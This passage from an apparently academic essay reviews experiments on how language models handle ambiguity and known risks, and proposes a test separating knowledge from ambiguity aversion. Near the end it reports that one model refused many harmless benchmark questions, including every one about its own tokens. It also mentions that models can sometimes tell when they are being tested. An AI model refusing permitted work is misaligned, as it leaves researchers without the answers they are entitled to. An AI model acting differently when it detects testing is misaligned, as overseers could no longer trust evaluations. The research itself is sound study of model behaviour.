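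Even an AI agent that faithfully copied human behavior would not necessarily become bolder as it became more capable. Heath and Tversky define the feeling of competence by what people know relative to what can be known, and they note that drawing attention to missing information reduces it. A simple shop agent with two models of its customers might judge that it knows nearly everything relevant about them. A more capable agent might notice that neither model includes competitors, seasons or changing tastes, and so judge itself less competent even though it knows more.

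## How language models choose when probabilities are unknown

Most language models that researchers have tested on bets like Ellsberg's prefer the known odds. None of the experiments varies how much the model already has, so it is unknown whether this preference weakens as a model becomes better off.

### Ellsberg's urns

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 questions from psychology experiments to twelve language models from 2022 to 2024, asking each question 100 times. In one question, taken from Ellsberg's 1961 article, the model chooses between the known and the unknown urn for a bet on red, then again for a bet on black. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B all gave the ambiguity-averse answer in all 100 runs, which is also the answer most people give. This was the only question on which all four matched the human majority every time.

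GPT-4 never followed expected utility theory on Ellsberg's question, though it did in every run of a question about loss aversion and in 92% of runs of a question about distorted probabilities. A general dislike of gambles therefore does not explain its answers to Ellsberg's question.

These models are now several generations old. Across the six questions about preferences, the large newer ones were 27 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to answer as people do, which Bini and colleagues suspect is partly due to training on human ratings. That figure pools ambiguity aversion with five other patterns, including impatience, so it can't show that ambiguity aversion itself grew.

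Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the open-weight models Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B. The options were two urns, one with 25 red and 25 black balls and the other with 50 balls in an unstated mix. Drawing red from either urn paid the same prize, such as $30. The researchers varied the prize, the wording and the order of the options.

Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, whereas only about half of the Italian bank clients in the previous section preferred it. The version of Olmo3 that answers without first writing out its reasoning looked neutral because it chose mostly by the order of the options.

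Switching on reasoning made Qwen3-4B close to neutral toward known risks. It then took gambles with stated odds almost exactly when their average payoff was higher than the sure amount, but it still preferred the known urn.

That combination is also a simple case for the theory, because under variational preferences extra money never changes a risk-neutral agent's choices. For such an agent to become less ambiguity averse as it grew richer, it would have to follow some other rule, such as a smooth ambiguity model with falling aversion.

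### The effect of sadness

Tak and colleagues also tried to change the models' emotional state without changing the urns. They either told a model to act as a sad person or added a pattern associated with sadness to its internal activity. In people, sadness tends to weaken ambiguity aversion.

Sad instructions made Qwen3-4B slightly more likely to choose the known urn, while the internal change made it less likely, especially when the prize was large. The internal change also made the reasoning version of Olmo3 choose the known urn less often. Qwen3-8B behaved erratically.

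A model that chooses the known urn less often is not necessarily less averse to ambiguity. A model that picks at random chooses the known urn half the time, just as an ambiguity-neutral model might. In separate tests, Tak and colleagues found that stronger emotional steering made choices somewhat less consistent with the axioms of rational choice, so some of the shift may reflect more random choices.

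Another limitation is that the experiment tests the effect of sadness rather than poverty. It is useful here mainly because it changes something about the agent while keeping its information fixed, as a test of wealth would have to do.

### What an urn choice measures

Tak and colleagues describe the models' ambiguity aversion as far stronger than is typical of people. Their result shows that the models choose the known urn more often, but as with the Italian survey question, this doesn't measure how strong the aversion is. A model that values the known bet at $15.00 and the ambiguous one at $14.99 picks the known urn as reliably as a model that values them at $15 and $5. The researchers also had the models give their most probable output each time, which can turn a slight preference into the same choice every time.

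Changing the prize doesn't solve this problem, because maxmin and multiplier agents like those in the earlier examples would choose the known urn whether the prize was $10 or $100. To measure how strongly the models avoid ambiguity, researchers would have to find their matching chances, as Baillon and Placido did for people.

In the experiment by Tak and colleagues, only red balls paid, so a model could also have chosen the known urn because it expected the unknown one to hold fewer red balls. Bini and colleagues ruled out this explanation by using Ellsberg's pair of bets, but their 100 runs all repeated one version of a famous puzzle that was probably in the models' training data.

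Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, gives a more general warning about urn tasks. The method in that work measures how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility. It assumes that the agent chooses option i with probability

P(i) = exp(α × EU_i) / Σ_j exp(α × EU_j),

where EU_i is the option's expected utility under the agent's own beliefs. The sensitivity α is zero if the agent chooses at random, and a very large α means that it almost always picks the best option.

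Helzner applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and urns like Ellsberg's, and varied the setting that controls the randomness of the models' output. Changing this setting clearly affected α in two of the four combinations of model and task. Helzner explicitly draws no conclusion about ambiguity aversion, because a formula built on a single set of beliefs cannot test for it.

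Suppose an agent always takes the known urn, whether the bet is on red or on black. If it thinks that red has probability p in the unknown urn, and a win has utility 1, the known urn is better by 0.5 − p for red and by p − 0.5 for black. One of these is negative unless p is 0.5. The formula therefore gives this pair of choices a probability of at most 25%, the same as if the agent had tossed a coin for each bet, even though it consistently avoids ambiguity.

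Choices alone also reveal little about beliefs. The formula predicts that the agent takes the known urn for a bet on red 88% of the time if p is 0.4 and α is 20, but also if p is 0.45 and α is 40. Helzner's fuller design recovers α well from many choices, but at realistic sample sizes it leaves beliefs and utilities poorly determined and hard to tell apart. Anyone who wants to hold a model's beliefs fixed therefore has to measure them separately.

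### Known risks across generations

There is much more evidence on how newer models treat known risks. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, where the tokens were only a score. A risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount in a tie has a measured certainty equivalent of about 9.5. Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, while GPT-5.1 reached 9.29 and GPT-5.6 reached 9.49.

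The newer models are therefore bolder in the sense that they accept gambles that older ones refused. The odds were known, so the reason can't be a weaker dislike of ambiguity. The older models could do the arithmetic, and most of them worked out the expected value even when they chose the other option, but they more often let details of the scenario override it. Among GPT answers that maximized expected value, the share that ignored the scenario altogether rose from 35% in the older model to 93% in the newer one.

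Claude Opus 5 was an exception to the trend. It was strongly risk averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios, while most other current models stayed near neutral in almost all of them. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that greater capability therefore doesn't make risk neutrality inevitable.

Some of that apparent caution may not be risk aversion. In one scenario, an AI system could choose between making 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and taking a gamble with even odds of making 80 or 10 that way. Opus 5 chose the sure 14 in one response, explaining that it did not value independence for its own sake and that oversight catches its errors. If more autonomy is not a gain for the model, turning down the gamble does not show risk aversion.

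Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found risk aversion in all twelve models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The models chose between portfolios described by their average return and standard deviation, and had to answer with a single letter. Having to answer at once may explain part of this risk aversion, because Mikaelson and colleagues found that early models came closer to risk neutrality when they could write out their reasoning first.

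Buchanan and Foster score a portfolio as

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²),

where μ is the average return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. Take one portfolio with an average return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and another with 6% and 15%. The first scores higher if β is below 4/739, or about 0.0054. By their estimates GPT-4o mini, with a β of 0.004, would choose the first, and GPT-4o, with 0.007, would choose the second.

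Buchanan and Foster also showed that training can set this attitude directly. Llama 3.1 8B started with a β of about 0.009. They retrained one copy toward 0.0001 and another toward 0.0045, and each copy's choices closely matched its target. Both copies would take the riskier portfolio in the example, which the original would refuse. So if two generations of a model differ in boldness, the cause may be a training decision rather than the newer model's greater ability.

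### Larger stakes and missing wealth

None of these experiments on risk specifies how much the model, or the person it acts for, already owns, though several come close. Mikaelson and colleagues varied the average payoff of the bets from $10 to $10 million. Each bet paid either half or one and a half times its average. The table shows roughly what share of the average payoff each model would give up to get a sure payment instead.

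| Model | Average payoff $10 | Average payoff $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral at every stake size. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the four models in the table may be imitating people, who also tend to be more cautious with large sums, or that safety training makes them more careful when more is at stake.

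Another possibility is that a model assumes a level of wealth when none is stated. An agent with logarithmic utility and $100,000 in savings would give up almost nothing on a $10 bet, about 6% on a $100,000 bet and about 13% on a $10 million bet. That resembles the rise for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it doesn't explain why the Claude and Gemini models gave up 5% or more at $10. With $10 million in savings, the agent would give up only about 0.1% on the $100,000 bet. An experiment that leaves wealth unstated can't show whether a model's attitude depends on the stakes alone or on the stakes relative to the wealth it assumes.

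The portfolio study can't answer this question either, because its formula determines the answer in advance. If both average returns in the earlier example rise by 10 percentage points, the investor is better off with either portfolio, but now prefers the riskier one only if β is below 4/819, or about 0.0049. An investor with a β of 0.005 would therefore switch from the riskier portfolio to the safer one. This greater caution follows from the quadratic formula, and Buchanan and Foster did not test whether the models behave this way.

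Mikaelson and colleagues also changed who received the tokens. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 for its own tokens and 7.76 when it chose for a person. Claude Opus 5 was also more careful with a person's tokens, while four of the nine models showed no such difference. The shop agent's balance belongs to someone else, so a model's attitude to its "own" resources may not carry over to the money it manages.

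In another version, the final number of tokens determined how many extra graphics processors (GPUs) an AI system would receive for future work. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious when the processors were for itself, with a certainty equivalent about half a token lower. GPT-5.6 Sol's level of caution did not change. Because computing power was the prize, the result concerns the value of additional resources, not the effect of already having them.

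The closest test of past success was an added sentence saying that the model had taken the uncertain option last time and that this had worked out well. It was one of about thirty additions, including irrelevant ones such as the day of the week. Most of them barely changed the choices of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. However, the reported measure excludes the fifth of the results that varied most, so it doesn't show whether the sentence about past success had an effect.

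### Agents at work

An agent working on its own meets ambiguity whenever its instructions leave something open. A coding agent may have to guess which of two databases its user means, or stop and ask. Its logs can show how often it asks, and a new version that asks less often will look bolder.

In the following made-up example, a correct guess is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth nothing. Asking always leads to the right database, but takes time.

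| Agent | Chance that the guess is right | Chance used to decide | Value of guessing | Value of asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60–80% | Lowest, 60% | 6 | 6.5 | Asks |
| Knows its user better | 68–72% | Lowest, 68% | 6.8 | 6.5 | Guesses |
| Is less averse to ambiguity | 60–80% | Middle, 70% | 7 | 6.5 | Guesses |
| Has a more impatient user | 60–80% | Lowest, 60% | 6 | 5.5 | Guesses |

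The log would look the same for all three new versions, although only one of them is less averse to ambiguity. Users may also give a better agent different work or change how much it may do without approval. An agent with more permissions can act in cases where the old version had to ask.

Records of what went wrong also give only a partial picture of an agent's caution. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, may describe actions that a model took on assumptions it had not checked, but assumptions that turned out to be correct are less likely to attract attention. Helzner notes more generally that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, because the outcome also depends on luck. To judge an agent's caution from such cases, a reader would need to know how often it faced a similar choice, what it believed at the time and what checking would have required.

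Apparent caution can also change between versions for reasons that have little to do with uncertainty. Mikaelson and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same questions as its predecessor, Opus 5, which had refused none of its 17,750 questions. Opus 5.5 refused many, including every question about tokens for itself. On the choice about autonomy, it refused 89% of the time if the gamble came first and 1% of the time if the sure option came first. Counting refusals as caution would make the new version look far more cautious, but a preference about the gamble itself should not depend on the order of the options.

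### A test that would separate the causes

The missing experiment would vary an agent's resources and the ambiguity it faces independently. It could use the shop agent's new plan, which has either an 80% or a 20% chance of making $100, as long as the agent doesn't learn which model of its customers is right. The agent would start with nothing in half of the trials and with $200 in the other half, which it would keep whatever happened.

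In each trial, the agent would first state how likely it thinks each model is, giving a range if unsure. It would then give its certainty equivalent for a known 50% chance of $100, and finally its matching chance for the new plan.

The table shows the results the test would give for three agents, each of which becomes bolder for a different reason. The first number in each cell is the result when the agent has nothing, and the second is the result when it has $200.

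| What changes | Stated weight on the first model | Value of the known 50% chance | Matching chance of the new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of risk weakens | 30–70%, then the same | $25, then $47 | 38%, then 38% |
| Dislike of ambiguity weakens | 50%, then the same | $38, then $38 | 38%, then 48% |
| Ambiguity shrinks | 30–70%, then 45–55% | $50, then $50 | 38%, then 47% |

The first agent has maxmin preferences and values x dollars at √x. The second has multiplier preferences, with utility −e^(−0.01x) and θ = 0.2. The third is a risk-neutral maxmin agent that has learned more by the time it has $200. Any of them might switch from a sure payment to the new plan as its balance grew, but the three measurements together would show why it switched.

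The agent should also face the reverse bet, which pays if the plan fails. As in the Rotterdam experiment, matching chances that add up to less than 100% would show ambiguity aversion, not just a low estimate of the plan's chances. The first agent in the table, for instance, has a matching chance of 38% for each bet, a total of 76%.

Asking the agent for its beliefs is a weak point, because the weights it states may not be the ones that drive its choices. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) similarly treats forming beliefs from observations and making a decision from those beliefs as separate steps. Researchers could check the stated weights by giving the agent new evidence for one of the candidate models. If its stated weights change but its choices do not, then holding those weights constant does little to hold its real beliefs constant.

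The $200 must also matter to the agent. A model may read the figure and then ignore it when comparing the bets, particularly if it simply computes expected values. An agent that earns and spends its own balance over a long task would give a stronger test than a sentence in a prompt. But the agent may also learn as it earns, so the researchers should add the extra money at random.

A capable model may be bolder than a weaker one because it knows more or because it dislikes ambiguity less. Having both bet on an urn filled in secret would help to separate these explanations, since neither model can know more than the other about the urn's contents. If both state the same weights, a higher matching chance for the capable model would point to a weaker dislike of ambiguity. On a real software task, the capable model may also face less ambiguity, so running both tasks would help to show how much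 of its boldness comes from knowledge.

The models compared should differ in training only in what makes one more capable. Otherwise, a difference between them may reflect the kind of retraining that Buchanan and Foster did. Testing one model with different amounts of time to reason would avoid that problem, though reasoning time is only one part of competence.

The test should use many different situations instead of repeating one puzzle a hundred times, and it should vary the order of the options. It should record which bets the agent accepts and how much it stakes.

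Finally, some of the choices should arise during ordinary work. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model acts as an agent, and that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. A coding agent could be given a large or small reserve of computing time. It would then choose between a repair with a long record and a new one whose success depends on an unknown fault, keeping the reserve whichever it chose. If a larger reserve made it choose the new repair more often, but did not affect its choices between repairs with known success rates, that would be direct evidence for the pattern premise 1 describes.
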